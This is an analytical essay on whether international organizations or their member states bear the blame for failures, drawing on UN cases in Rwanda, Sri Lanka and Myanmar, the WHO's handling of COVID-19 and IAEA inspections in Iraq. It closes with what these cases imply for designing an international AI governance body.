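In *Only as Fast as Its Troop Contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) measured how long countries took to deploy troops for 28 UN peacekeeping operations between 1991 and 2015. Countries deployed faster if they depended on the UN's payments for their soldiers or if a nearby conflict threatened to harm them.

All the contributors to a mission deal with the same headquarters, so its habits cannot easily explain why one battalion arrives months before another, but the governments' own incentives can. This supports the view that member states are to blame for delays like the one in Rwanda after the Security Council enlarged the force. Comparing contributors is less useful for judging headquarters, because slow paperwork in New York could delay every battalion by the same amount, and the comparison would not show it.

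## Whom do governments, inquiries and the public blame?

Most people learn about a failure from a minister's statement, then newspaper comment, and perhaps years later the summary of an official inquiry, rather than from a statistical study or the cables. Their beliefs affect which organizations keep their money and powers. But these beliefs are weak evidence of what caused the failure, because many of the people assigning blame have something to lose.

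A government that helped to write a bad policy can make an international organization a scapegoat by telling voters that the organization imposed it. It can also use the organization as a smokescreen, by pointing out that dozens of governments took part in the decision and all had to compromise. The organization's staff seldom answer back. Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2024), in *No place to hide*, argue that officials depend on governments for their authority, so they would rather accept blame quietly than remind the public who voted for the policy. This is only a tendency, since some recent research finds organizations defending themselves more openly. Where it holds, an investigator can infer almost nothing from officials' silence, because they stay silent whether or not they are at fault.

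In the 1990s, the UN oil embargo against Iraq set off a humanitarian crisis. Critics blamed the Secretary-General, the Security Council or the members as a whole, but no single government, not even the United States, received most of the blame.

### When governments can hide

Many political scientists conclude from such cases that governments can always shift blame onto an international organization, because its decision-making is so complicated. Zangl and colleagues think that whether governments can do this depends on the kind of failure.

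A failure to act occurs when an organization cannot adopt any policy that might solve the problem. In such cases, they expect the public to blame the governments that blocked a decision, because the governments that wanted one will name those that blocked it. Russia was blamed in this way for the Security Council's inaction over the humanitarian crisis in Syria. Staff can rarely block a decision alone, and they usually want their organization to make one.

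A failure to perform occurs when an organization adopts a policy that turns out to be poor. Several bodies will have shaped the policy, and outsiders can't easily tell which government pushed for what, so the organization takes the blame.

A failure to comply occurs when a policy is adequate but someone ignores it, as when Italy disregarded the European Union's rules on public finances. Governments that followed the policy have good reason to blame those that didn't. Zangl and colleagues therefore expect the public to blame the offending government.

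They tested these predictions on four disappointments in the European Union (EU). They chose the EU because it may be the most complicated international organization, and if governments cannot escape blame there, they probably cannot in simpler ones. In 2011 the EU failed to agree on a substantial intervention in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi was using his army against the population. In 2014 it imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, which some critics called too soft and others too costly for Europe. Its emissions trading scheme did little to limit carbon dioxide, and several members' national climate plans fell short of what the EU had agreed under the Paris Agreement.

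Zangl and colleagues searched eight quality newspapers, two each from Germany, France, Britain and Austria. They covered one year for each foreign policy case. For the climate cases, they covered emissions trading from 2008 and national plans from October 2016, both to June 2020. The search produced 1,614 articles, of which 397 were relevant. They counted a statement only if it came from an identifiable speaker, concerned a definite failure and named a political actor as responsible.

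| Case | Kind of failure | Statements | Blaming individual governments | Blaming the EU or its members collectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | To act | 100 | 57% | 43% |
| Sanctions on Russia | To perform | 197 | 31% | 69% |
| Emissions trading | To perform | 147 | 14% | 86% |
| National climate plans | To comply | 130 | 53% | 47% |

(For emissions trading, the article prints 123 statements against the EU and 21 against individual governments, which leaves three missing. The first figure was probably meant to be 126, which fits both the total and the percentage.)

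The differences within each pair of cases are large, at 26 percentage points for foreign policy and 39 for climate, and are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the kind of failure does seem to matter. There is much weaker support for the further claim that individual governments become the main target when the organization fails to act or members fail to comply. If each statement had an even chance of blaming individual governments, at least 57 out of 100 would do so about one time in ten, and at least 69 out of 130 (53 per cent) about one time in four. The evidence may be weaker still, because several statements may come from the same article or politician and so not be independent.

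A more serious limitation is that Zangl and colleagues put blame for the EU's officials and blame for all its governments in one category. For instance, they counted an emissions trading critic's complaint about "the weakness of government resolve" as a statement against the EU. The 86 per cent figure therefore does not show that the public blamed the staff.

The kinds of failure are also less distinct than they look in the table. The EU imposed economic sanctions on Libya and sent humanitarian aid, which one could call a poor policy rather than no policy. Zangl and colleagues classified the case as a failure to act because the public saw it that way, but the public's view is what they were trying to explain.

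Zangl and colleagues acknowledge some limits. The British newspapers did not clearly show the pattern in either pair of cases. All four cases come from one organization, and they warn that the prediction for poor policies may not hold in simpler organizations, where people might see which governments were responsible. They also argue that public blame cannot stray too far from the truth because journalists, experts and rival politicians expose implausible accusations, but they have no independent measure of whether those blamed deserved it.

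If they are right, governments have an unfortunate incentive to adopt a symbolic policy rather than none when they can't agree on one that would work, because the organization will take most of the blame when the policy fails. The "safe areas" in Bosnia look very much like an example. Governments would not supply the troops their promise required, and for years afterwards people spoke of the UN's failure at Srebrenica.

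### Does Rwanda fit the prediction?

The prediction for Rwanda depends on which decision counts as the failure. If it was the Council's decision not to reinforce its peacekeepers in April 1994, that was a failure to act, and the prediction is that the public would blame the United States and any other government that obstructed reinforcement. But the Council also adopted a policy that month by voting to cut the force, and the prediction for a bad policy is that the public would blame the UN. The shortage of troops after 17 May looks more like a failure to comply, although no resolution obliged any particular government to send soldiers.

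Reactions were just as mixed. In December 1999, after the UN had published its reports on Rwanda and Srebrenica, the Christian Science Monitor's *Global Guilt Complexes* asked whether the fault lay with the UN, the world's one superpower or neighbouring states. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* calls the Carlsson report an indictment of the United Nations, though the inquiry criticized governments as well as staff. Two articles cannot show what the public thought, which would require counting statements about Rwanda, as Zangl and colleagues did for the EU.

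There is, however, good evidence against one step in their argument, that governments that favour a decision will expose those that block it. In April 1994 Nigeria wanted reinforcements, but it voted with everyone else to reduce the force, and no government had to cast a veto in public. Some of the most damaging details about the American position came from diplomats speaking twenty years later. A government can evidently block a decision without becoming an obvious target for blame if the others give up before the vote.

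### What the Petrie panel found in Sri Lanka

An official inquiry should be a better guide than newspaper comment because its members can read the files, but whoever commissions it decides what to publish.

In the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, from August 2008 to May 2009, the army trapped the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, in a shrinking part of the north called the Wanni. At least 360,000 civilians were trapped with them, and shelling, illness and starvation killed many, perhaps as many as 40,000. In 2010 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a panel of experts on accountability for the war. The panel told him that the UN's conduct had been a low point for the organization, and on its advice he appointed a second panel, led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official.

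*Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action* (Petrie, 2012) assessed how the UN acted during the final stages of the war in Sri Lanka and afterwards. Petrie's panel reviewed about 7,000 documents, including internal exchanges with the Sri Lankan government, according to UN News' *Following report on activities in Sri Lanka war, Ban determined to strengthen*. It also interviewed staff and diplomats.

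Much of what the panel found supports the culture explanation. Its chapter on the UN's failure, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *UN Internal Review*, describes an "institutional culture of trade-offs". Officials believed that they could get aid into the Wanni only by keeping quiet about who was killing civilians. The panel thought this was a false choice, because the UN had enough separate agencies and mandates to negotiate for access and condemn the killings at the same time. Some senior staff in Colombo, the capital, did not see preventing the killing of civilians as their responsibility, and their superiors did not correct them. No foreign government had an obvious reason to instil this view of the job.

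The panel also found that headquarters told member states what it thought they wanted to hear, instead of what they needed to know. It discussed this under cultural challenges too, but staff who adjust a briefing to suit governments may be acting on the reaction they anticipate. They had some grounds for doing so, since the Security Council was deeply ambivalent about even discussing a country where the UN had no peacekeeping or political mission, and UN members did not formally consider the situation until the war was over.

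The panel's report can be quoted to blame either the UN or its member states. In the executive summary, which Sri Lanka Brief's *Decision-making across the UN was dominated by a culture of trade-offs* reprints, the panel wrote that "most crucially" the UN had not used all its political tools and had not kept governments or the public fully informed. In the chapter, it wrote that "above all" the UN's action lacked political support from member states. These statements are compatible but differ in emphasis.

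The panel's list of seven failings is more useful. Five concern the UN's own arrangements, one concerns governments' outdated way of dealing with such crises, and one is shared, because governments gave too little political support and the Secretariat did too little to build it. Of the five, only the lack of a shared sense of responsibility for human rights violations is plainly cultural. The others are muddled crisis management, overlapping offices, a field team designed for development work, and senior staff with too little rank or experience of war. Governments had helped create some of these problems. The General Assembly, for instance, had established the post of resident coordinator, the UN's senior official in a country, to oversee development projects.

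The UN did not publish everything that the panel wrote, and it blacked out passages of the public version. In a leaked draft, quoted in the New York Times' *Leaked Report on Sri Lanka Critical of U.N* (2012), the panel wrote that "many" senior staff did not think it was their job to prevent the killing, where the chapter has "some". TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie’s Report* (2015), on a site sympathetic to the Tamil cause, reproduces text about a meeting at headquarters on 12 March 2009. According to this text, several of the UN's most senior officials did not stand by its casualty figures, calling them unverified, and participants questioned the UN human rights office's plan to release a statement that cited the figures and mentioned possible crimes. If the text is genuine, the caution came from the top of the Secretariat, and the cuts protected the officials responsible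 for it.

Petrie's panel held the Sri Lankan government and the Tamil Tigers primarily responsible for the killings. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the panel's allegations against the government as unsubstantiated and biased.

### What Rosenthal found in Myanmar

After the Petrie report, the UN adopted the "Human Rights Up Front" initiative to prevent a repetition. In 2017 the army of Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators later found that the violence amounted to crimes under international law. Human Rights Watch (2019) published a letter in which 16 organizations described the UN's failure to stop the violence "or even draw attention to" it.

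This time governments pressed for an inquiry. According to Burma Campaign UK's *Independent Inquiry into the Involvement of the UN in Myanmar*, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, after resolutions of the General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council. Rosenthal was asked to examine the UN's involvement in the country from 2010 to 2018, so his inquiry covered the UN system rather than the crimes or the foreign policies of its members. His report was 34 pages long, compared with 128 for Petrie's, including annexes.

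Rosenthal found that the UN had followed "a fragmented strategy rather than a common plan of action", according to a Reuters report in The Irrawaddy. Senior officials in New York could not agree whether to criticize Myanmar openly or rely on quiet diplomacy. He also thought the Security Council had given the Secretariat too little support. He said the responsibility was collective and called the episode a "systemic failure", the phrase Petrie's panel had used seven years earlier.

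A finding of collective responsibility may well be accurate, but it does not help anyone decide what to change. It also makes it hard to hold any particular official or government to account, although nineteen organizations had written to Guterres in March 2019 to support an inquiry that would ensure accountability as well as draw lessons.

The UN had changed its official policy since Sri Lanka, but it was silent again in much the same way in Myanmar. Defenders of the culture explanation would say the new policy had not changed how staff thought, while defenders of the state explanation would say it had not changed the Security Council, where China was protecting Myanmar. Both would have expected a second failure, so it does not show which explanation is right.

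### The World Health Organization and COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) was blamed by its largest donor. The WHO convened its emergency committee on 22 January 2020, three weeks after it first learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. The committee was divided, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

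On 24 January President Trump publicly thanked China for its "transparency". In April, with American deaths rising quickly, he suspended funding for the WHO and accused it of mismanaging the outbreak and helping to cover it up. In May he told Tedros that the organization lacked independence from China, and in July his government gave notice of withdrawal. The timing suggests that he was at least partly shifting blame, since he had himself accepted China's account in January, but the accusation could still be true.

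On 14 January the WHO passed on the Chinese authorities' statement that they had found no clear evidence of transmission between people, and for weeks it praised their cooperation. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings from that January, in which WHO officials complained that China was not giving them the data they needed. The officials evidently did not believe their own praise. They seem to have feared that they would lose what little access they had if they criticized China publicly, as UN staff in Sri Lanka had feared for their aid convoys. Fear of a government's reaction explains the praise better than ignorance does, though the government they feared was China's, not the accuser's.

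In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, which includes all the WHO's members, asked for an impartial evaluation. Tedros appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead an Independent Panel, which could question governments but not compel them to answer. In its report of May 2021, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the panel concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days sooner. It also found that governments had left the organization short of money and power, and that the international health rules they had written slowed it down. It called February 2020 a "lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. It is therefore doubtful how much the eight days mattered, since an earlier alarm would have helped only if governments had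 responded to it.

The dispute also shows that the three kinds of failure fit a real case only loosely, so an accuser can choose the description that implicates the most convenient culprit. The late declaration was a failure to perform, which suggests that the organization was at fault, while China's slowness to share information was arguably a failure to comply, which implicates China. The inactivity in February implicates nearly everybody else.

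President Biden cancelled the American withdrawal in January 2021, but Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office in 2025. The one-year notice period ended on 22 January 2026, and the United States now considers itself to have left, without having paid its contributions for 2024 and 2025. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The Independent Panel had recommended that WHO staff be able to investigate outbreaks in any country at short notice, but governments did not give them that power when they amended the health rules in 2024.

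### Is the UN only the sum of its members?

On 2 December 2003 Richard Holbrooke, who had served in President Clinton's cabinet as ambassador to the UN, spoke at the genocide memorial in Kigali (Council of American Ambassadors, *Remarks at the Genocide Memorial in Kigali, Rwanda*). He argued that the fifteen governments on the Security Council, above all the United States, France and Britain, were responsible for the decision to pull the peacekeepers out, because the UN was "nothing more—or less—than the sum of its members". If Washington had offered to fly in even a small force from its bases in Germany, he said, other countries would have followed and the Council would have passed the necessary resolutions.

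Holbrooke was criticizing an administration in which he had served, which makes him more credible than a diplomat who blames foreigners. He risked little personally, though, because he had been ambassador to Germany during the killing. He was more candid than Clinton, who had said in Kigali in 1998 that people like himself had not fully appreciated "the depth and the speed" of the killing. The American embassy had received the informant's warning nearly three months before the killing began.

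His account of the vote is mostly right, but one detail undermines the general argument that the UN is only the sum of its members. He said that the Council ignored Dallaire's request for reinforcements, but the Secretariat apparently never passed it on. This suggests that UN officials can act independently of the member states.

Toni Erskine approaches the same claim as a philosopher, asking what an institution needs before people can sensibly say that it has duties and deserves blame. To have what she calls institutional moral agency, an institution must have an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities and does not depend on exactly who they are. It must also last over time, think of itself as a unit, and be able to reach decisions and act on them. Companies and states usually meet these conditions, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

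The UN easily passes some of these tests. It has outlasted several of its founding members, including Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, and its procedures produce decisions that no single government chose. Its capacity to act is more doubtful because of the Security Council veto and its reliance on soldiers lent by member states. Erskine therefore separates an institution's internal features from the "enabling conditions" that let it use them. An organization may be able to deliberate but lack the means to carry out its decisions, like a person locked in a room who knows that a child is drowning outside. We would not blame that person for failing to rescue the child, but we might blame them for not shouting for help, and an organization that cannot act might be blamed in the same way for not raising the alarm.

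This fits the evidence better than Holbrooke's formula does. The Secretariat could not have sent 5,000 soldiers to Kigali or broken through to the Wanni, but it could have told the Council what it knew. Erskine also asks who should bear the duty when the UN cannot act. It would naturally fall to states with the means to act, alone or together. On that view, a deadlocked Council does not release those states from their duty, least of all any that helped cause the deadlock.

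Blaming an institution leaves open the question of how to punish it. Carnegie Council's *Responding to "Delinquent" Institutions* (2005), a report on a workshop that discussed punishing bodies such as the UN, quotes Lord Thurlow's eighteenth-century remark that a corporation has "no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked". Governments usually punish an organization by withholding money or leaving. When the United States left the WHO, much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decisions of January 2020, such as patients in poor countries and staff who joined later.

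## Was the nuclear inspectorate or its member states at fault for missing Iraq's weapons programme?

After the Gulf War of 1991, some critics wanted to take nuclear inspection away from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to David Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997). The agency's inspectors had visited Iraq for years while the government built a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they inspected. The IAEA kept the job, and several proposals for an international AI body now use it as their model.

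The IAEA has a secretariat in Vienna, led by a Director General, and a Board of Governors made up of 35 member states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections, or "safeguards". Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency sets this at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

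Iraq declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and inspectors came twice a year. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that the inspectors missed Iraqi scientists converting uranium, testing enrichment equipment and separating plutonium elsewhere at Tuwaitha. The inspectors also missed large secret plants that Iraq was building or running in other parts of the country. Fischer cites a press report that weapon designers from four nuclear powers, after studying documents collected by inspectors, thought Iraq had been at least three years from a crude bomb.

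### What governments had agreed to show

Routine inspections followed a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Member states negotiated it in a committee in 1970 and 1971. They disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and their compromises left gaps that Iraq later used.

| Limit on routine inspection | How it helped Iraq | Later change |
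|---|---|---|
| Inspectors saw only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities | Scientists did secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha | The 1997 Additional Protocol opened every building on a declared site |
| States did not have to report uranium at an early stage of processing | Iraq produced over 100 tons of ore concentrate and fed it to a secret conversion plant | The Protocol covered material from mines to waste |
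| States could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to report a new plant | Iraq had several large plants under construction | In 1992 the Board required earlier design information |
| Exporters did not report sales of nuclear equipment | Iraq imported centrifuge parts and special power supplies | Voluntary reporting began in 1993, and the Protocol made some of it compulsory |

Governments also kept what they knew to themselves. In the year before the war, some were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they gave the agency no evidence. Fischer, a former agency official, writes that governments were "loath" to share intelligence with any international organization because doing so might expose their sources. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest a kinder reason, that evidence about purchases would not have shown inspectors where to go. That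 would not explain why governments said nothing about Tarmiya, an enrichment site that at least one of them already suspected.

Iraq also had a say in who inspected it, since a state could reject inspectors the agency proposed. According to *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the early 1980s, Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection since 1976, and the procedures required advance notice. The Soviet Union had supplied one of Iraq's reactors.

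Underfunding is a weaker part of the case against governments. The agency had few inspectors, and its workload grew enormously once the NPT put whole countries under safeguards. But under the existing inspection routine, a bigger budget would mostly have paid for more visits to the same buildings.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The model agreement begins by requiring safeguards on all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. During the negotiations, South Africa proposed covering only declared material. The proposal failed because a state that meant to cheat could leave material undeclared.

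Over the next two decades, inspectors nevertheless came to check only whether declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. Trevor Findlay, an Australian scholar of disarmament, calls this "cultural drift" in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022). The agency did not train inspectors to notice signs of undeclared work or encourage them to look for any. Findlay reports that safeguards veterans, and even people who negotiated the agreements, still can't explain how the drift happened.

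This is good evidence for the culture explanation, because governments had considered the narrow rule and rejected it. But the same governments wrote the detailed procedures that sent inspectors to a few agreed points. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text and the way the agency applied it, but think the text mattered more.

The agency's timetable for Iraq is a clearer case of staff following a rule that no longer served its purpose. They set the number of visits by the amount of material in each reactor rather than in the whole country. Iraq had more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in total, but less than that in each of its two reactors, so it got two inspections a year. A government in a hurry to make a bomb would use the fuel from both, and during the Gulf War Iraq planned to do so, starting immediately after an inspection to have six months before the next one. Fischer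 thinks the plan was technically implausible, but he calculates that Iraq's total stock would have justified at least four visits a year, which would have cut the gap to three months.

However, more visits probably would not have revealed the secret programme. A high bank of earth hid much of Tuwaitha from the reactors, and Fischer doubts that even far more curious inspectors would have learned much, though as a former official he may be generous to his colleagues. The bank also doesn't explain every failure. Iraq had secretly produced plutonium inside safeguarded facilities, as Australia's delegate complained in a 1991 IAEA document, although the quantity was only a few grams.

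The agency was still calling Iraq's compliance "exemplary" just before the war, according to Hymans's (2014) review of a history based on the agency's internal archive. By then the press had reported Iraqi nuclear smuggling, and Israel had bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981 because it suspected a weapons programme. Findlay defends the inspectors by saying they were not permitted to use press reports, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that the agency could have used open sources and did not review them systematically. Findlay does not say who imposed the ban, so it is hard to know whether to blame the staff or the governments for it.

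### Why nobody asked to look elsewhere

The agency might have got inspectors past the bank of earth by requesting a special inspection. Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allowed this if the agency considered its information "not adequate" for its task. The inspection needed the state's agreement, but if the state refused, the Board could order it to let the inspectors in at once. If it refused again, the Board could report it to the UN Security Council.

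Accounts differ on how often the agency had used this power. *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* (Los Angeles Times, January 1992) reports about half a dozen special inspections in 20 years, all to recheck declared fuel. Rosenthal and colleagues count only one before 1993, which Romania's government requested to clarify its predecessor's activities. On either count, the agency had never used the power to search for a site that a government was hiding.

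Officials may have left the power to request special inspections unused because they expected governments to object. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* that the agency's narrow focus came partly from a belief that states would not accept a "police-like" operation, as well as from the workload and a lack of suitable techniques. Findlay adds that special inspections came to seem too politically sensitive to start. These accounts suggest an anticipated reaction, but it was one only if officials considered requesting a special inspection in Iraq and then dropped the idea.

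There is little sign that agency officials wanted to request special inspections at undeclared sites in Iraq but suppressed the requests. Fischer writes that until the Gulf War the agency "had no occasion" to make such inspections, which would be an odd way to describe suppressed requests. If officials thought Iraq's record was exemplary, they had no request to suppress. But a former inspector had warned that Iraq could divert material to places outside inspection, and he wanted governments to loosen the constraints on inspectors.

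Governments sometimes did support an inspectorate that complained. In September 1981 Director General Sigvard Eklund told the Board that the agency could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Pakistan had rejected extra measures because its agreement did not mention them. Eklund's report brought pressure on both governments, and nine months later his successor, Hans Blix, told the Board that there had been significant progress and that effective verification was again possible. But asking to search a hidden site would have been harder. The two reactors were declared, and Eklund took care not to accuse anyone of a breach.

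The governments' secrecy also made a request for a special inspection less likely. Rosenthal and colleagues are not sure that the agency could have followed up even if somebody had told it about Tarmiya a year earlier, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify one. But under paragraph 73, the only test is whether the agency's information is adequate. The idea that the Director General needed a compelling case developed through practice. Most likely, officials at first avoided special inspections because they expected a fight with governments, and their successors stopped considering them at all. By the 1980s, habit was probably the main obstacle in Iraq, although governments had helped to form it.

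### New habits and new powers

After the war, the Security Council gave the agency unrestricted access in Iraq. Blix assigned the work to an Action Team that reported directly to him rather than to the Department of Safeguards, and the United States told the inspectors where to look. Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of one site in June 1991, but the inspectors saw lorries carrying away parts of enrichment machines. By the end of October, seven inspections had uncovered three enrichment programmes and work on a bomb. The agency had gained access, intelligence, Security Council backing and a new team all at once, so this success does not show which of these it had needed to find the programmes earlier.

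Blix told the Board in July 1991 that the agency could find hidden activities if it had intelligence about suspect sites, a clear right to reach them at short notice and the Security Council's support. All three depended on governments. As Director General, Blix had good reason to emphasize them over his own staff's habits, but the Board's response partly supports his view.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed, with little opposition, that the agency had the right to carry out special inspections, a power it had held all along. But the Board added that it expected such inspections "only" on "rare occasions", and its decision did not mention outside information, which Blix had asked to use. Germany and Belgium objected to the omission. According to The Washington Institute, the wording led some people to treat special inspections as a theoretical option that nobody need ever use. In a 2023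 study of disarmament inspections for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Robert Kelley warns that once inspectors give away rights under a mandate, they are hard to recover.

North Korea was a better test of the agency's existing powers than Iraq, because inspectors went there in 1992 under an ordinary safeguards agreement. Their samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not once as it claimed. American satellite pictures then showed two apparent waste stores that it had not declared as nuclear sites. Blix requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The Board demanded access within three months. North Korea refused again, and the Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which could not make North Korea comply.

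The agency had therefore detected cheating without the powers it later gained, once its staff looked for undeclared material and a government shared what it knew. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the cheating was easier to detect because the suspect sites were at or beside declared ones. Much of Iraq's secret work had also been done at or beside declared sites.

The new powers came in the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the secretariat drafted in 1996 and the Board approved in May 1997 after member states negotiated changes. States that accept it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of some equipment. Inspectors can seek access to places outside declared sites when they have a question or find an inconsistency, and can take environmental samples there. But states choose whether to join. By March 2009, 85 states without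 nuclear weapons had adopted it, while Brazil, Egypt and Iran were among those that had not.

Governments bargained hard over the contents. Before the secretariat presented its draft, they had dropped an American proposal that states report equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Germany resisted strengthening safeguards until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Governments were this reluctant even after Iraq's programme was discovered, so officials in the 1980s were probably right to think they would not get such powers.

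The IAEA later wrote that inspectors with the Protocol's authority would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for buildings on a declared site, but inspectors would still have needed a reason to look for the plants at other locations.

### Accurate findings in 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The American and British governments later accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear programme, and in November 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), they carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations by 17 March 2003, nearly all without warning.

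The inspectors could check several of the accusations directly. Some governments had given the agency documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, but its analysts and outside experts found that the documents were forged. Iraq had also tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the Bush administration said were for centrifuges. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything but rockets. None of the magnets that Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing.

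On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme, as the United Nations recorded. According to Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003), US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes to the Council after ElBaradei had rejected it. The agency believed it could give credible assurance within another two to three months. Instead it withdrew its staff on 17 March because an attack was coming, and the invasion began within days. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

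The agency's staff had given its most powerful member a finding it plainly did not want to hear. Hawkins and colleagues thought pressure from the United States and others left the inspectors in Iraq with little autonomy. In this case the pressure did not change the finding, but the inspectors could not make governments act on it.

The invading governments had some grounds for doubt. The finding was provisional, and it did not settle whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, which a separate commission under Blix was investigating. The agency had also been badly wrong about Iraq before, and only two Iraqi experts had agreed to private interviews without a tape recorder. But these were reasons to continue the inspections, and both ElBaradei and Blix had asked for months more. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, ElBaradei recalls that he refused to believe an Iraqi official who told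 him and Blix during the inspections that war was a "done deal" whatever they did.

The IAEA had also repeatedly asked governments for specific information that inspectors could follow up. It received somewhat more towards the end, but described what it got as limited. Before 1991, governments had not told the inspectors everything they knew about Iraq. In 2003 they claimed to know more than the inspectors did, and some of the evidence they handed over was forged.

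## What does the question of blame imply for the design of an international AI body?

The IAEA's record in Iraq illustrates two ways an international inspectorate for advanced AI could fail. Its staff could stop looking for what governments hide, or governments could ignore its accurate reports. Its designers have to decide which failure worries them more, because some safeguards against one make the other more likely.

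### What exists in December 2026

Governments have created several bodies to study or discuss AI, but none that inspects it. The UN General Assembly set up two of them, both limited to non-military AI, in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who issue a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year.

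The Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the experts, and their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They first met in person in April, according to the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. The experts found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the skills to assess the most capable new models, as The Standard reported in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A fuller report is due in 2027.

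National AI safety institutes have had a network since November 2024. Its ten founders, among them Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, called themselves "technical organisations" in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). China is not a member. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

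The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans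 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

China has also founded an organization by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it as an "independent intergovernmental" body, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

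Of these, only WAICO looks like an international organization in the usual sense. The UN panel relies on other UN offices for support, the network connects national agencies, and the dialogue is between two governments. If one of those three disappointed people in the next year or two, it would be hard to blame bureaucratic culture, because it has hardly any bureaucracy.

### Four jobs for an AI body

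An international AI body could assess the science, set standards, inspect what companies and governments do, or build advanced AI itself. Its staff would have very different powers in each case.

The UN's AI panel is the main example of scientific assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments wanted UN officials to handle only the panel's administration and logistics. UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, he explains, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice about the rules. The negotiators were guarding against this rivalry between agencies rather than a bad bureaucratic culture.

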